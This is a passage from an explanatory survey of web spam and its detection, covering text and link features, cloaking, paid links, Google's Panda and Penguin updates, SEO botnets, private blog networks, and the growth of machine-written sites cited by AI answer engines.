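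Urvoy and colleagues, whose work Castillo and Davison summarise, compared the code of pages instead of their words. They removed the text, tag names and attributes from each page, leaving only brackets and punctuation, and compared what remained using the same sampling technique. Pages from one template match even if their words differ completely, so one known spam page can lead to others by the same author.

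### Signs on a single page

Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, looked for signs of spam that a program can compute quickly as each page comes in. They hand-labelled a random sample of 17,168 English pages from the 105 million pages that Microsoft's MSN Search had crawled in August 2004, and found that 2,364 (13.8%) were spam. The crawler favoured important pages and already used some spam filters, so spam was probably more common on the web as a whole. In a separate sample, about 70% of pages in the .biz domain were spam, and none in .edu.

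Keyword stuffing makes pages longer, and spam was more common among longer pages. But in almost every length range less than half the pages were spam, so filtering by length alone would mostly catch legitimate pages. Title length was a better signal, because some search engines gave titles extra weight and spammers stuffed them with keywords. The median title had about 5 words, and most pages with titles of 24 or more words were spam, though only 1.2% of pages had titles that long. Average word length helps detect a rarer trick, running words together ("freepictures", "freemp3") to match queries typed without spaces. The average page had a mean word length of 5 letters. Half of the pages with a mean of 8 letters were spam, as was every sampled page with a mean of 10.

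#### Compressibility

Some spammers repeated their content several times on one page to raise term frequency. A file compressor is a convenient way to detect this because it stores the second copy of a passage as a reference to the first. Suppose a simplified compressor stores each new character in one byte and each reference in three, and the text is "cheap flights" ten times in a row. The phrase has 14 characters, including the space after it, so the text has 140. The compressor stores the first 14 characters and one instruction to go back 14 characters and copy the next 126. That takes 14 + 3 = 17 bytes, for a compression ratio of 140/17, or about 8.2. A 140-character text without any repetition has a ratio of 1.

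Ntoulas and colleagues used gzip, a common compression program that also gives frequent characters shorter codes, so ordinary pages compress too. The median ratio was 2.1, and 70% of the sampled pages with a ratio of at least 4.0 were spam. A spammer can lower the ratio by adding ordinary text. In the example, adding 140 characters of unrepetitive prose to the repeated phrase lowers it to 280/157, or 1.8. Stitched pages like the German operator's, whose sentences don't repeat within a page, would compress like ordinary pages.

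#### Common words and likely sequences

A small set of words, such as "the", "of" and "and", makes up much of ordinary English text. On the median page, the 200 most common words made up about 38% of the text. People rarely type these words into a search engine, so pages built from search terms contain fewer of them, as do pages built from random dictionary words. Spam was more common among pages with a low share of common words.

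A spammer can make a page's share of common words look normal by repeating one of them, so Ntoulas and colleagues also counted how many of the 500 most common words each page contained. The median page contained 13% of them. Among the few pages that contained 75% or more, the proportion that were spam rose sharply.

Random words in the right proportions would pass both tests, but they would come in the wrong order. Ntoulas and colleagues therefore counted how often each run of three words occurred in the whole collection, and gave each page a score:

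score = −(1/k) × [log P(run 1) + … + log P(run k)]

Here k is the number of runs on the page, and P(run) is the number of times a run occurs in the collection divided by the total number of runs. A high score means the page consists of rare runs. Spam was more common among pages with very high or very low scores. The researchers attributed the high scores to random text and the low ones to repetitive spam.

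A rare subject can also raise this score, so a second version uses the probability of the third word given the two before it. If "terms and" occurs 1,000 times and "terms and conditions" 800 times, the probability of "conditions" after "terms and" is 0.8, however rare the whole phrase is. This score is the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, which here is only a table of counts. Stitched text scores almost the same as normal text, because in a page of 15-word sentences only two of every 15 three-word runs cross from one sentence into the next, and the rest come from within real sentences.

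Words that don't fit the place where they appear can also reveal spam. At AIRWeb 2005, Mishne, Carmel and Lempel compared the word frequencies of blog comments with those of the posts above them. They expected a comment linking to an adult site to use different words from the personal diary entry it appeared under. Their measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, adds up p × log(p/q) over all words, where p is a word's frequency in one text and q its frequency in the other. They assumed that the comments on a post fall into two groups, and treated the group whose word frequencies differed more from the post's as spam. The method needs no training examples, though the first experiments were small. A spammer could get round it by copying a few sentences from the post into the comment.

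### Combining the features

The best single feature, the compression ratio, caught only 660 of the 2,364 spam pages, so Ntoulas and colleagues trained a decision tree on all the features together. A decision tree is a flow chart of threshold tests. The training algorithm, C4.5, chooses the feature that best separates spam from the rest at each point. For example, their tree classifies a page as non-spam if its score for five-word runs is below 13.73 and it contains at most 62 of the 1,000 most common words.

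They split the sample into ten parts, trained the tree on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. They then tried two ways of combining ten trees. In bagging, each tree learns from a different random selection of the pages, and the majority decides. In boosting, each new tree gives more weight to the pages that earlier trees got wrong.

| Method | Spam pages caught, of 2,364 | Wrong labels, of 17,168 |
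|---|---|---|
| Calling every page honest | 0 | 2,364 |
| Compression ratio alone | 660 | 2,068 |
| One decision tree | 1,940 | 788 |
| Ten trees, bagging | 1,995 | 562 |
| Ten trees, boosting | 2,037 | 526 |

The best version caught 86.2% of the spam, and 91.1% of the pages it flagged were spam. Its 526 errors were 327 missed spam pages and 199 honest pages wrongly flagged, so it passed 98.7% of honest pages. (The 97.8% in Spirin and Han's survey is the share of passed pages that were honest.)

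These figures come from pages collected in one month, when spammers had no reason yet to avoid the features. Ntoulas and colleagues expected accuracy to fall over time, since some features are easy to fake, but thought it would be hard to fake all of them at once. They suggested running these quick tests first and saving slower ones, such as comparing runs of words between pages or analysing links, for the pages that passed.

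### Cloaking

All of these tests work only if the search engine has the same page that visitors get. Spammers can get around them by cloaking, which means sending one version of a page to the crawler and another to people. The server recognises a crawler by its IP address or by its user-agent, a label that software sends when it requests a page. The crawler can then get a good article that passes the text filters, while visitors get an advertisement for something else. Some cloaking is harmless, such as sending crawlers a copy without menus and ads.

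Fetching a page once as a crawler and once as an ordinary browser can reveal cloaking, but many honest pages also change between visits. At AIRWeb in 2005, Wu and Davison presented a test based on the words that three copies of a page have in common, as Ntoulas and colleagues describe it. Their later method, which Castillo and Davison summarise, uses up to four copies. If the first crawler copy and the first browser copy are identical, the page passes. If they differ enough, the program fetches one more of each. It flags the page if the two crawler copies match and the two browser copies match, but the crawler's version differs from the browser's. A news page that changes every minute passes because all four copies differ. A cloaked page that changes with every request, as the German operator's pages did, would pass for the same reason.

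The test finds harmless cloaking as well as the deceptive kind, so Wu and Davison also trained a classifier to tell them apart. Its features include whether the crawler's copy has more words, links or descriptive tags than the browser's. Their follow-up paper, *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web*, notes that Perkins, an early writer on search spam, regarded any cloaking based on the user-agent as spam. It also describes Najork's patent for a toolbar that would send the search engine a signature of each page as the user saw it. This avoids the need to disguise a crawler, but pages that change quickly could still produce errors.

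The main obstacle is the number of requests. Castillo and Davison consider it infeasible to request every page several times, and suggest testing a sample of suspicious pages or reusing copies from earlier visits. Chellapilla and Chickering, whose work Spirin and Han describe, chose pages by their likely value to spammers. They took the 5,000 most popular queries and the 5,000 that earned the most advertising revenue, and fetched the top 200 results for each query four times. A crawler that pretends to be a browser also breaks the convention that crawlers identify themselves, and according to folklore among search marketers, spammers exchange lists of crawlers' IP addresses.

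Redirection achieves the same result as cloaking. Google penalised BMW's German site for a page that used JavaScript to send visitors elsewhere. Most search engines did not run JavaScript at the time, so they did not follow the redirect. Until about 2005, a spammer could also tell the crawler that a page had temporarily moved to a reputable site. Search engines treated the two addresses as copies of one page and sometimes listed the spammer's address, which took searchers to spam.

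### Shared datasets and link neighbours

The Microsoft studies used the company's own crawls and labels, so their results are hard to compare with anyone else's. Yahoo prepared two collections for general use, WEBSPAM-UK2006 and WEBSPAM-UK2007, each a crawl of part of the .uk web. Researchers competed on them in the Web Spam Challenge, a series run with the AIRWeb workshops. Castillo and Davison describe guidelines for such collections that list spamming techniques with examples, so that judges look for those techniques regardless of whether they like the page. Judges still disagreed, with one labelling effort reaching an agreement score of 0.56, somewhat better than the 0.45 in the SpamRank study.

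The Challenge measured how well a method identified spam hosts, not how much it improved search results. Removing thousands of spam hosts that never rank doesn't change what searchers see. Castillo and Davison also warn that scores can depend on how researchers split the data, since hosts from the same domain may be in both the training and the test set.

In *Know your neighbors* (2006), Castillo and colleagues used links to correct a classifier's labels for individual hosts, since hosts that link to each other tend to be either both spam or both honest. In one of their methods, stacked learning, the classifier first gives every host a spam score based on the host's own text and link features. It is then retrained with the average score of each host's neighbours as an added feature.

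Suppose the first round gives a host a score of 0.45, just under a cut-off of 0.5, and its four neighbours 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.75. The new feature is the neighbours' average, 0.85, and the retrained classifier will probably flag the host. An honest shop with an overlong title might score 0.55 at first, but the retrained classifier can clear it if its neighbours average 0.1. The procedure can run for a few rounds, until accuracy stops improving, and it takes little compute because the classifier runs only a few times.

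Castillo and Davison report that adding neighbours' spam scores made the classifier more accurate. It is less clear how much links help in general. Spirin and Han describe a later study in which newer learning algorithms got excellent results from text features that take little computation, and adding link features that take much more, such as PageRank, barely improved them. That study doesn't directly contradict the stacking result, since a neighbour's spam score and a page's PageRank carry different information. But it suggests that a better algorithm could have given earlier researchers some of the gains they got from links. Neighbours can also mislead a classifier when spammers post pages or links on honest sites, as they did in the Naver samples.

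### What the text features measured

Castillo and Davison tell judges to treat spam and quality as separate scales, since a dull page that nobody needs can be free of spam and a useful site like BMW's can contain it. The text features measure neither quality nor truth. If a 300-word page in original, ordinary prose under a short title claimed that a vitamin cures diabetes, the classifier would most likely pass it. The page's compression ratio, share of common words and word sequences would all be normal, and it would share few runs of words with other pages. The weather site, on the other hand, ranked second on the list of suspicious sites because weather forecasts repeat much of the same wording.

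Spammers repeated words, copied text and filled in templates because writing thousands of separate pages would have cost too much, and the features measured the patterns these shortcuts left. Ntoulas and colleagues thought a detector could be imperfect as long as it changed the "economic balance for a would-be spammer", and they hoped that effective spam would eventually cost more to make than genuine content.

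## Paid links, hacked sites and the detection of whole campaigns

Reputable companies also used bought links. During the 2010 Christmas season, the American department store J.C. Penney ranked first or close to it on Google for "dresses", "bedding", "area rugs" and many other products. David Segal, a reporter at The New York Times, asked a search consultant, Doug Pierce, to find out why. Pierce searched a public index of links and found 2,015 pages that linked to Penney's site with phrases such as "casual dresses" and "little black dress", as Segal reported in *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search* (February 2011). Most had nothing to do with clothes. One was on a site about nuclear engineering and another on a site about casinos. Segal concluded that somebody had paid for the links. Penney denied authorising them and dismissed the firm that handled its search marketing.

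Matt Cutts, who led Google's spam team, confirmed that the links broke Google's rules, and staff manually pushed Penney's pages down. Penney's average position for 59 search terms fell from 1.3 on February 1 to 52 on February 10. Google had already caught the site breaking its rules three times.

The link-farm detectors would have struggled with this case. Penney had plenty of legitimate links, so its spam mass would have been low, and the pages that carried the bought links had no obvious connection to each other. The best clue was that the linked words didn't fit the pages they were on, which a person notices at once.

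### Panda and Penguin

On February 24, 2011, less than two weeks after Segal's article, Google announced a ranking change, later known as Panda, that noticeably affected 11.8% of its queries. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) describes the targets as sites that copy from others or are not very useful. Google had worked on the problem for more than a year, and the change dealt with content rather than links, so it was not a response to the Penney affair.

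Google compared Panda's effects with data from a browser extension that let people block sites they disliked. Panda had not used these data, yet it affected 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites. This suggests that Panda lowered sites people disliked, but it does not show how many good sites Panda also lowered. In April, Google (2011) extended the change to all English-language users and began using some of the blocking data in the ranking itself, so those data could no longer serve as an independent check. Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) reports that Panda noticeably changed the results of 6–9% of queries in most other languages.

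Penguin followed in April 2012 and targeted keyword stuffing and link schemes. Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012) shows a page whose links have nothing to do with its text, which software has reworded until it makes no sense. Penguin noticeably changed the results for about 3.1% of English queries and 5% of Polish ones, because spammers targeted Polish more heavily. These percentages don't measure how much spam it removed.

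At first, Penguin lowered the ranking of a whole site, and Google refreshed the list of affected sites only from time to time, so an owner who had cleaned up a site had to wait for the next refresh to recover. In September 2016, Google announced that Penguin would update continuously and would devalue spam instead of affecting the whole site. The wording suggests that a suspect link now usually just stops counting toward a site's ranking.

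### Ignoring a link or punishing the site

If a search engine punishes sites for bought links, a buyer can lose rankings it earned honestly. But the engine can't tell who paid for a link, so a company could buy bad links to a rival's site to get it punished. If the engine ignores the links instead, this attack fails, but a buyer who gets caught loses only the price of the links.

In *Purchased Fame*, Van Goethem, Miramirkhani and colleagues (2019) bought links to see what effect they had. They revived 12 expired websites from archived copies, left them untouched for at least four months, and then ordered one package of links for each, at prices from $6 to $86. The cheapest packages consisted mainly of links in fake user profiles on other people's sites. Most of the others came from private blog networks, which are groups of blogs that an operator runs to sell links.

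On Google, the expensive packages brought no apparent improvement over the next three months, and two of the sites fell. On Bing, four sites rose from outside the top 50 to first place, and packages in every price range produced such jumps. Van Goethem and colleagues suggest that Google may have penalised the two sites that fell, in which case anyone could get a competitor penalised by buying links to its site. The evidence for this is weak, since only two sites fell and the experiment had no sites without bought links for comparison. Clearer evidence comes from 2013, when Google uncovered a private blog network called Anglo Rank and penalised the customers' sites along with the network's own.

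Google also allows companies to buy links as advertising, as long as the links carry the nofollow tag used against comment spam or the newer "sponsored" tag. The rule depends on the seller's honesty, and customers who pay for a better ranking want links without the tag. Van Goethem and colleagues found relatively few tagged links on private blog networks and many on pages with comment spam. The tag doesn't identify paid links because spammers can leave it out, but its absence helped the researchers' software tell the two kinds of spam apart.

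### Tracing pages to one operator

Pierce found the Penney links by looking at all of them together. Security researchers did the same on a much larger scale, trying to work out which pages belonged to the same operator. *deSEO* (John, Yu and colleagues) examines an attack that used more than 5,000 legitimate domains and attracted over 81,000 visits, and presents a system to detect such attacks automatically.

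Wang, Savage and Voelker infiltrated a similar operation, a botnet (a group of hacked machines or sites under one operator's control) that they called GR (*Juice*, 2013). Its software gave Google's crawler a page about a popular search topic, assembled from search results and linking to other hacked sites. It sent people who arrived from a Google search to a scam, such as a fake antivirus program. Everyone else, including the site's owner, saw the original page.

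The researchers contacted about 40 owners of hacked sites before one sent them the code. The code contained a hidden diagnostic page that appeared when a visitor's browser label included a certain phrase, so they could confirm that a site belonged to the botnet without judging its text or links. They found more sites by following the links on the pages meant for Google and by running fake members of the botnet, which requested search terms and the addresses of other members from the operator's server.

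Over nine months the researchers found 1,497 hacked sites, with 695 active on average. The operator concentrated links on a few of them. In one period, 12 sites received 100 to 1,000 links a day from the others, while 532 received fewer than ten. This resembles the link farms that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina described, except that the operator changed the favoured sites from time to time. When the operator released a new version of the software on November 1, 2011, most of the sites running the previous version switched almost at once, which independent site owners would not do.

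For ten days in April 2011, this small botnet accounted for 58% of the cloaked results that the researchers found in Google searches for trending topics. On April 24, it accounted for 3,041 of the 4,426 they found.

For *Search + Seizure* (2014), Wang, Der and colleagues had to tell apart many operators selling counterfeit luxury goods. From November 2013 to July 2014 they ran 100 searches a day for each of 16 brands or product categories and checked the first 100 results. They found 2.7 million poisoned results, which led through 27,008 "doorway" sites, most of them hacked, to 7,484 shops.

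Many doorways used a form of cloaking that older tests miss. The server sent the same code to crawlers and people, but in a browser the code opened a frame that covered the whole page with the shop. A crawler that didn't run the code found only keywords. Comparing the copies sent to crawlers and browsers, as Wu and Davison did, cannot reveal this cloaking, so the researchers loaded pages in a simulated browser and looked for frames that filled the window.

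To link shops and doorways to operators, they labelled 491 pages by hand and trained a classifier on the tags and settings in the pages' code. Operators build many shops from the same templates, so the code is similar even when the brands differ. The classifier matched 86.8% of pages it had not seen to the correct campaign out of 52, compared with 1.9% for random guessing. The researchers checked its most confident predictions against other evidence, such as shared payment processing or customer support, added the confirmed pages to the training set, and repeated the process. IP addresses, which had exposed the German operator in the earlier Microsoft study, were little help because unrelated sites now often shared hosting.

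The 52 campaigns accounted for 58% of the poisoned results but only 11% of the shops. A search engine that stopped these campaigns would therefore remove more than half of the poisoned results, though thousands of shops would remain.

Private blog networks are harder to recognise because they imitate ordinary sites. Van Goethem and colleagues found that pages in these networks were longer than those of other sites, with a median of 833 words against 395. About 78% of the networks' domains appeared to have had a previous owner, compared with 48% of other domains. An expired domain often keeps its old incoming links, so a spammer who buys one also gains the trust those links pass on. Google's current rules forbid this and give the example of casino pages on a former elementary school's domain.

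The researchers used the fact that a network has to link to its customers. Starting from 50 known blogs, they followed the outgoing links to possible customers and then looked up which other sites linked to those customers. They labelled the resulting 1,027 sites by hand, found 252 more network blogs, and repeated the search from these to get 52,777 new sites.

A first classifier used features of each site's own pages, including the length of the linked phrases, the popularity of the sites they led to, and how much the pages resembled each other. It found 73.8% of the network blogs, and 87.7% of the sites it flagged were network blogs. A second classifier used the first one's results to estimate who the customers were, then used the number of customers each site linked to and the number of other suspected blogs that linked to the same ones. This raised both figures to more than 98%. The second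 classifier flagged 3,552 of the 52,777 sites, and a manual check of a tenth of the flagged sites found six errors.

Finding likely candidates matters as much as classifying them. In the labelled data, the second classifier wrongly flagged about one honest site in 200, which would be too many on the wider web, where network blogs are much rarer.

Van Goethem and colleagues then grouped the blogs by operator. Some operators had put dozens of sites on one IP address or registered them with one email address; the most-used email address had 475 domains registered to it. Others had hidden such connections, so the researchers also grouped any two blogs that shared at least 12 little-known customers. This placed 64% of the blogs in 108 groups, the largest with 540 sites. Some groups may combine separate networks, because a customer can buy from several. A provider can change its hosting and registration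 details cheaply, but it has to keep linking to its customers.

### Which interventions hurt the sellers

Asking site owners to clean up hardly affected the GR botnet. Wang and colleagues told nearly 70 owners that their sites were infected, and seven removed the software. More than half of the sites that were cleaned during the study had been infected for over two months. Google reacted faster than the owners, but during the surge in April 2011 it still needed more than 48 hours to start countering poisoned results, while their number for a search term nearly tripled within 24 hours of the first one appearing.

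The botnet's activity fell much further when it lost its main source of income. In mid-2011 the FBI acted against the fake antivirus business, and from July to October almost none of the botnet's search results sent people to scams. The operator tried pirated software and other schemes but did not regain the earlier level of activity. The evidence for this link is the timing of events in one botnet, but the researchers had followed the redirects and knew that most led to fake antivirus programs before the crackdown. The botnet itself survived. In October 2012, after its main server had disappeared, the researchers registered the backup addresses its software was designed to contact, and estimated from the requests that about 2,365 sites were still infected.

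Wang and colleagues estimated the counterfeit sellers' sales from their order numbers. The shops numbered orders in sequence, so two test orders showed how many others came between them. If one order gets the number 5,000 and another a week later gets 5,071, customers started 70 orders in between, or ten a day. This is an upper limit on sales, because the shops issued the number before payment. The researchers placed 1,408 test orders at 290 shops.

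Orders generally rose and fell with the number of poisoned results. When the poisoned results of one large campaign, KEY, dropped sharply in December 2013, its orders fell too, and its shops later stopped processing orders. The researchers could not tell whether Google had demoted the pages, warning labels had put searchers off, or the operator had stopped promoting them. Demotion has to push pages well below the top ten to reduce orders. Another campaign, MOONKIS, had almost no results in the top ten during most of March 2014 but hundreds in the top 100, and its orders held steady.

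Google's "This site may be hacked" label appeared on only 2.5% of the poisoned results. Google usually put it on a site's home page, while the pages that sent people to the shops were often deeper in the site. Labelling every poisoned result on the sites that already had a label would have raised the number of labels by half. Doorways worked for 13 to 32 days on average before the label appeared.

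Brand owners went to court to seize the shops' domains. Two firms acting for them seized almost 40,000 domains in about two years, but these included only 290 of the 7,484 shops in the study. A shop had typically been in the search results for about two months before its domain was seized. After one seizure, orders at a fake Abercrombie shop dropped immediately, but within 24 hours the operator had pointed the doorways to a new domain. Operators redirected doorways to new domains for 187 of the 290 seized shops. The legal process to seize a domain can cost 50 to 100 times as much as a new domain, which costs a few dollars.

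Wang and colleagues recommend acting against a whole campaign at once, because an operator who loses one shop or brand can send the same visitors to another. Payments might be a weak point, since the researchers' successful purchases went through only three banks, two in China and one in South Korea. The researchers did not test what would happen if those banks refused the sellers.

Private blog networks do not depend on scams for their income, so a crackdown like the one on fake antivirus programs would not affect them much. Of the 12,848 customers that van Goethem and colleagues identified, 37.5% were business sites and only 5.6% had served malware, phishing pages or other malicious content. Customers pay the operator for links whether or not their own sites earn anything.

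A search engine can still make the links worthless by finding the network and discounting all its sites. Van Goethem and colleagues expect better detection to make the business less profitable by raising operators' costs. For one provider, SEO Ways, they counted 796 new customers in a month and estimated revenue of at least $110,000, against about $6,000 for servers and domains. Their higher estimate for another provider, Marketing1on1, is less reliable because it multiplies the number of new links by the price of a package that contains at least ten. Even if detection forced SEO Ways to replace all its servers and domains every month, it would still make a large profit at these prices, as long as customers kept buying.

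## Machine-written pages at scale and the weakening of link signals

Operators of private blog networks and spammers who wanted to rank for thousands of searches both needed articles that looked genuine. They could pay writers, copy other people's text or fill in templates. Language models now write a passable article for a cent or two, which affects what a search engine can learn from both links and text.

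### Product reviews just before generated text spread

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, investigated the complaint that low-quality pages were taking over search results. They chose product reviews because many review sites carry affiliate links, which pay a commission when a reader clicks or buys. They collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Google for 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They got Google's results through Startpage, a privacy service that passes them on. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research engine that ranks 200 million popular pages by their words alone, using BM25.

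| Source | Pages with affiliate links | Spam sites among the most frequent sites |
|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 4 of 45 |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 19 of 62 |
| Bing | 42% | 14 of 62 |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 1 of 30 |
| All pages in ChatNoir's source collection | 2.35% | not counted |

Bevendorff and colleagues write in their abstract that the majority of search results use affiliate marketing, but these shares are all below half. The 2.35% is a poor baseline, since someone searching for "best anvils" wants reviews and most web pages aren't reviews. ChatNoir is a better baseline, though it found fewer reviews, and spammers have no reason to optimise pages for it.

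On average, pages nearer the top of the results had more affiliate links and more repetitive wording. The researchers could not use the averages at each rank to predict where a single page would rank.

Google made eleven substantial ranking updates during the study. After the August and September 2022 updates, several spam sites vanished from the results. The number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages also dropped after updates, then rose gradually until the next one. Bing reduced this number by almost 70% between February and August 2023, from a higher starting point. The researchers conclude that Google's results had improved somewhat by the end of the study, but that each update's effect was mostly short-lived.

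The two researchers who categorized the sites often disagreed about whether a site was a magazine or a "review farm", a site that mass-produces low-effort product lists. Among the sites that appeared most often, magazines were also the most common newcomers. Bevendorff and colleagues take this as a hint that adding a cheap review section to an established publication pays well.

### How much of the web language models write

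*DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) measures how many websites now consist mostly of text from language models, with little human input. The researchers used Binoculars, an open-source program that scores how machine-like a passage is. Binoculars makes too many mistakes to judge the web one page at a time. Because people still write most pages, many of the pages it flagged would be false alarms.

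The researchers removed menus and other repeated text and dropped pages that were short or weren't prose. They then scored 15 pages from each site and trained a classifier on the spread of the scores. In nine trials out of ten, the classifier missed at most 15.2% of machine-written test sites and wrongly flagged at most 0.70% of human ones when it used one page per site. With 15 pages, these figures fell to 1.5% and 0.12%. One human site that the classifier wrongly flagged hosts the Bible, probably because that text appears so often in language models' training data.

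They then classified 117,069 sites from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found that 7.3% were machine-written. The share was 2.0% among sites that first appeared in the archive in the second half of 2022 and 25.0% among those from the first half of 2025. For the first half of 2026 it was 20.9%, based on only 2,839 sites.

The decline since 2025 may be due to the classifier missing text from newer models. In September 2026 the researchers made 67 sites with Wix's latest AI website builder, and the classifier missed all of them. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and three other recent models. Pangram, a commercial detector, caught all the new Wix sites, but checking 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. The published shares are therefore lower bounds. They also cover only the 9% of about 1.3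 million sites that the researchers could classify, which are sites with plenty of English prose.

Answer engines cite machine-written pages too. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment and collected 26,266 different cited pages. The detector Pangram classified about 16% of the 19,154 pages whose text they could extract as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The ChatGPT figure is probably too low, because it matches the result of dividing by all the pages ChatGPT cited, including those whose text couldn't be extracted.

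Pangram made no errors on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts. But when Allaham and Diakopoulos tested it on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, it classified 31% as human. Some of those articles may have been written by people, but if not, the 16% is an underestimate.

An AI-written page isn't necessarily spam or inaccurate. Pangram flagged some pages on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers, and some from the Times of India. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the pages were accurate or why they were published.

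### Why a link tells less

PageRank treats a link as a vote by someone who could have linked elsewhere. These votes are most useful when there are many pages to choose from and a page can't rank well without them. Text that is easy to generate undermines both conditions.

The DeGenTWeb study gives an idea of the price. The researchers had a budget of $300 for generating test sites, which covered at least 1,172 sites with 15 pages each. That is less than two cents a page, though each page took two requests to a model. The text for a 15-page site therefore costs about 26 cents, much less than the few dollars for its domain. At this price, a spammer has no need to repeat, copy or stitch text, the shortcuts that the text filters of the 2000s looked for. (How those filters cope with generated text is a matter for later experiments.)

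Machine-written text also makes it easier to create links that pass as real endorsements. The researchers found 32 machine-written blogs on subjects such as jewellery and science, with no ads or affiliate links. All of them linked to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links to improve their search rankings. The blogs looked like independent publications, but their identical code exposed them, much as shared templates exposed the counterfeit sellers' campaigns.

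#### Narrow questions

A page needs links only to outrank the other pages that match the same search. On the scale where the average page has a PageRank of 1, a page without incoming links has 0.15. Thousands of pages match "best headphones", and nearly all of them outrank a page with 0.15. Perhaps three pages match "best headphones for side sleepers with hearing aids", and if none of them has many links, a page written for exactly that question can come first with 0.15.

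A page that answers a narrow question gets few visitors, so it was rarely worth paying a person to write one. Machine-written pages can be published in such numbers that their combined traffic may be worth selling. In the DeGenTWeb study, the largest group of sites with one owner has 18 sites, each devoted to one narrow subject, such as eggs, and each crediting all its articles to a single invented author. Together they have more than 290,000 posts. If each post drew one visitor a month, the owner would have 290,000 visits a month to sell to advertisers. Answer engines create more narrow searches by splitting a user's question into several more specific ones.

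#### Borrowed reputation

A page can also benefit from links that other sites give to its host. Suppose a newspaper's home page has a PageRank of 1,000 and 50 links. A new page that it links to gets 0.85 × 1,000/50 = 17 from that link, more than 100 times the score of a page with no incoming links. The new page gets this score even if no other site links to it and nobody has read it.

One way to get such a host is to buy an abandoned domain. He, Ardi and colleagues also ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025 and found 2,470 machine-written sites among the results. Of these, 1,669 had pages in the Internet Archive from before 2023. About a third of those older domains had been largely unused or had no archived pages from 2020 to 2022, compared with about 6% of other sites. CGS.org, for instance, belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later carried generic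 blog posts on topics from weather to tattoos. The study did not count how many old links these domains still had, so some buyers may have chosen a domain for its name rather than its links.

A marketer can instead rent a section of a working site, which is one explanation for the low-quality review sections in magazines. Posting on a forum or a blog host is free. The nofollow tag doesn't prevent this because it only affects links, while the post itself benefits from the forum's standing.

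#### Claims that travel without links

Link spammers wanted to bring people to a target page, so they had to link to it. Spammers who target answer engines only need the answer to repeat their claim to the reader. For example, someone who posts that a brand of pills cures insomnia doesn't need to link to the shop, because a reader who sees the brand name in an AI answer can search for it.

Link-based detectors have little to work with when a page neither links out nor receives links. Methods that spread distrust backwards from known spam can't reach a post that links to nothing. TrustRank gives a score of zero to a page that nobody links to, but it also gave zero to millions of honest sites. An engine that refused all such pages would have trouble with obscure questions, which often require little-known sources. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, 59% of the cited domains received only one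 citation, and nearly all the AI-written pages came from outside the 25 most-cited domains. The audit did not count incoming links, however, and a rarely cited domain may have many.

### Whether links still guard the entrance

A counterargument is that an answer engine can only cite what its search system finds. Google's AI features use its ordinary index and ranking, so a page that can't get into the results with the help of links shouldn't reach the language model either. The trade in links suggests that they still have some effect on ranking, since the 32 blogs in the SAPE group have no other visible source of income.

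Google keeps its ranking formula secret, so it is hard to say how much links count. Google (2024) has said that its core systems mainly rank individual pages, using many signals, but that it also considers some site-wide signals. Its current rules add that it generally presumes a new page to be as good as the rest of its domain. A new page on an established site can therefore benefit from the site's standing, and any links that support that standing point to the site's other pages.

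Ordinary search ranking also lets many machine-written sites through. In the Bing searches, 43.8% of queries returned at least one such site in the top ten results, and 63.5% returned one in the top twenty. The median rank of machine-written sites was 12, compared with 11 for other sites, so Bing barely demoted them. The queries were how-to questions, for which a generated page may be adequate, and Google may do better at demoting machine-written sites.

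Another way to test the reply is to compare the sources that AI answers cite with the top search results. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, gave 1,000 requests for rankings, such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones", to Google and to four AI systems. They measured overlap by dividing the number of domains in both lists by the number in either, so two lists of ten domains that share two have an overlap of 2/18, or 11%. The average overlap with Google's top ten was 4.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15.2% for Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

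The low overlap doesn't show that AI engines ignore whatever puts a page in the top ten, so it doesn't refute the reply. Gemini was using Google's own search, and its overlap was just as small as that of the others. An engine that runs several rewritten searches will cite pages from outside the top ten for the original question, even if ordinary ranking decides the results of every search it runs. A page can therefore be a source for the AI answer while being invisible to somebody who types the question into Google.

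The age of the cited pages is better evidence against the reply. For consumer electronics, the median age of cited pages ranged from 62 to 90 days across the three AI systems that Chen and colleagues studied, compared with 130 days for Google's results. For cars, it ranged from 148 to 217 days, compared with 493 for Google. Newer pages have had less time to collect links, which suggests that links have less influence on which pages the AI systems cite. Chen and colleagues could date only 43% to 93% of the pages, depending on the system and subject, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

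None of these studies counted the links to cited pages, which would settle the matter more directly. On the available evidence, the index keeps out pages that rank for nothing. But a page can easily rank for something when a question has few good answers or when its site already ranks.

### Google's rules of March 2024

On March 5, 2024, Google announced three new spam rules that match the methods above fairly closely. The rule on scaled content abuse forbids generating many pages of content mainly to manipulate rankings, "no matter how it's created", and replaced a narrower rule about automatically generated content. Google had already treated automation as spam if its main purpose was to manipulate rankings. Google said that newer methods made it hard to tell whether low-quality content was purely automated, and that the rule should also apply to human work.

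Search engines have good reason to judge a page by its purpose and not its authorship. A ban on AI text would need a reliable detector, and the open-source ones miss text from the newest models. It would also catch many ordinary firms, since the machine-written sites in the DeGenTWeb study include those of plumbers, heating contractors and clinics that generated articles to go with an appointment form. And it would not apply to a company that hired people to write 10,000 worthless pages.

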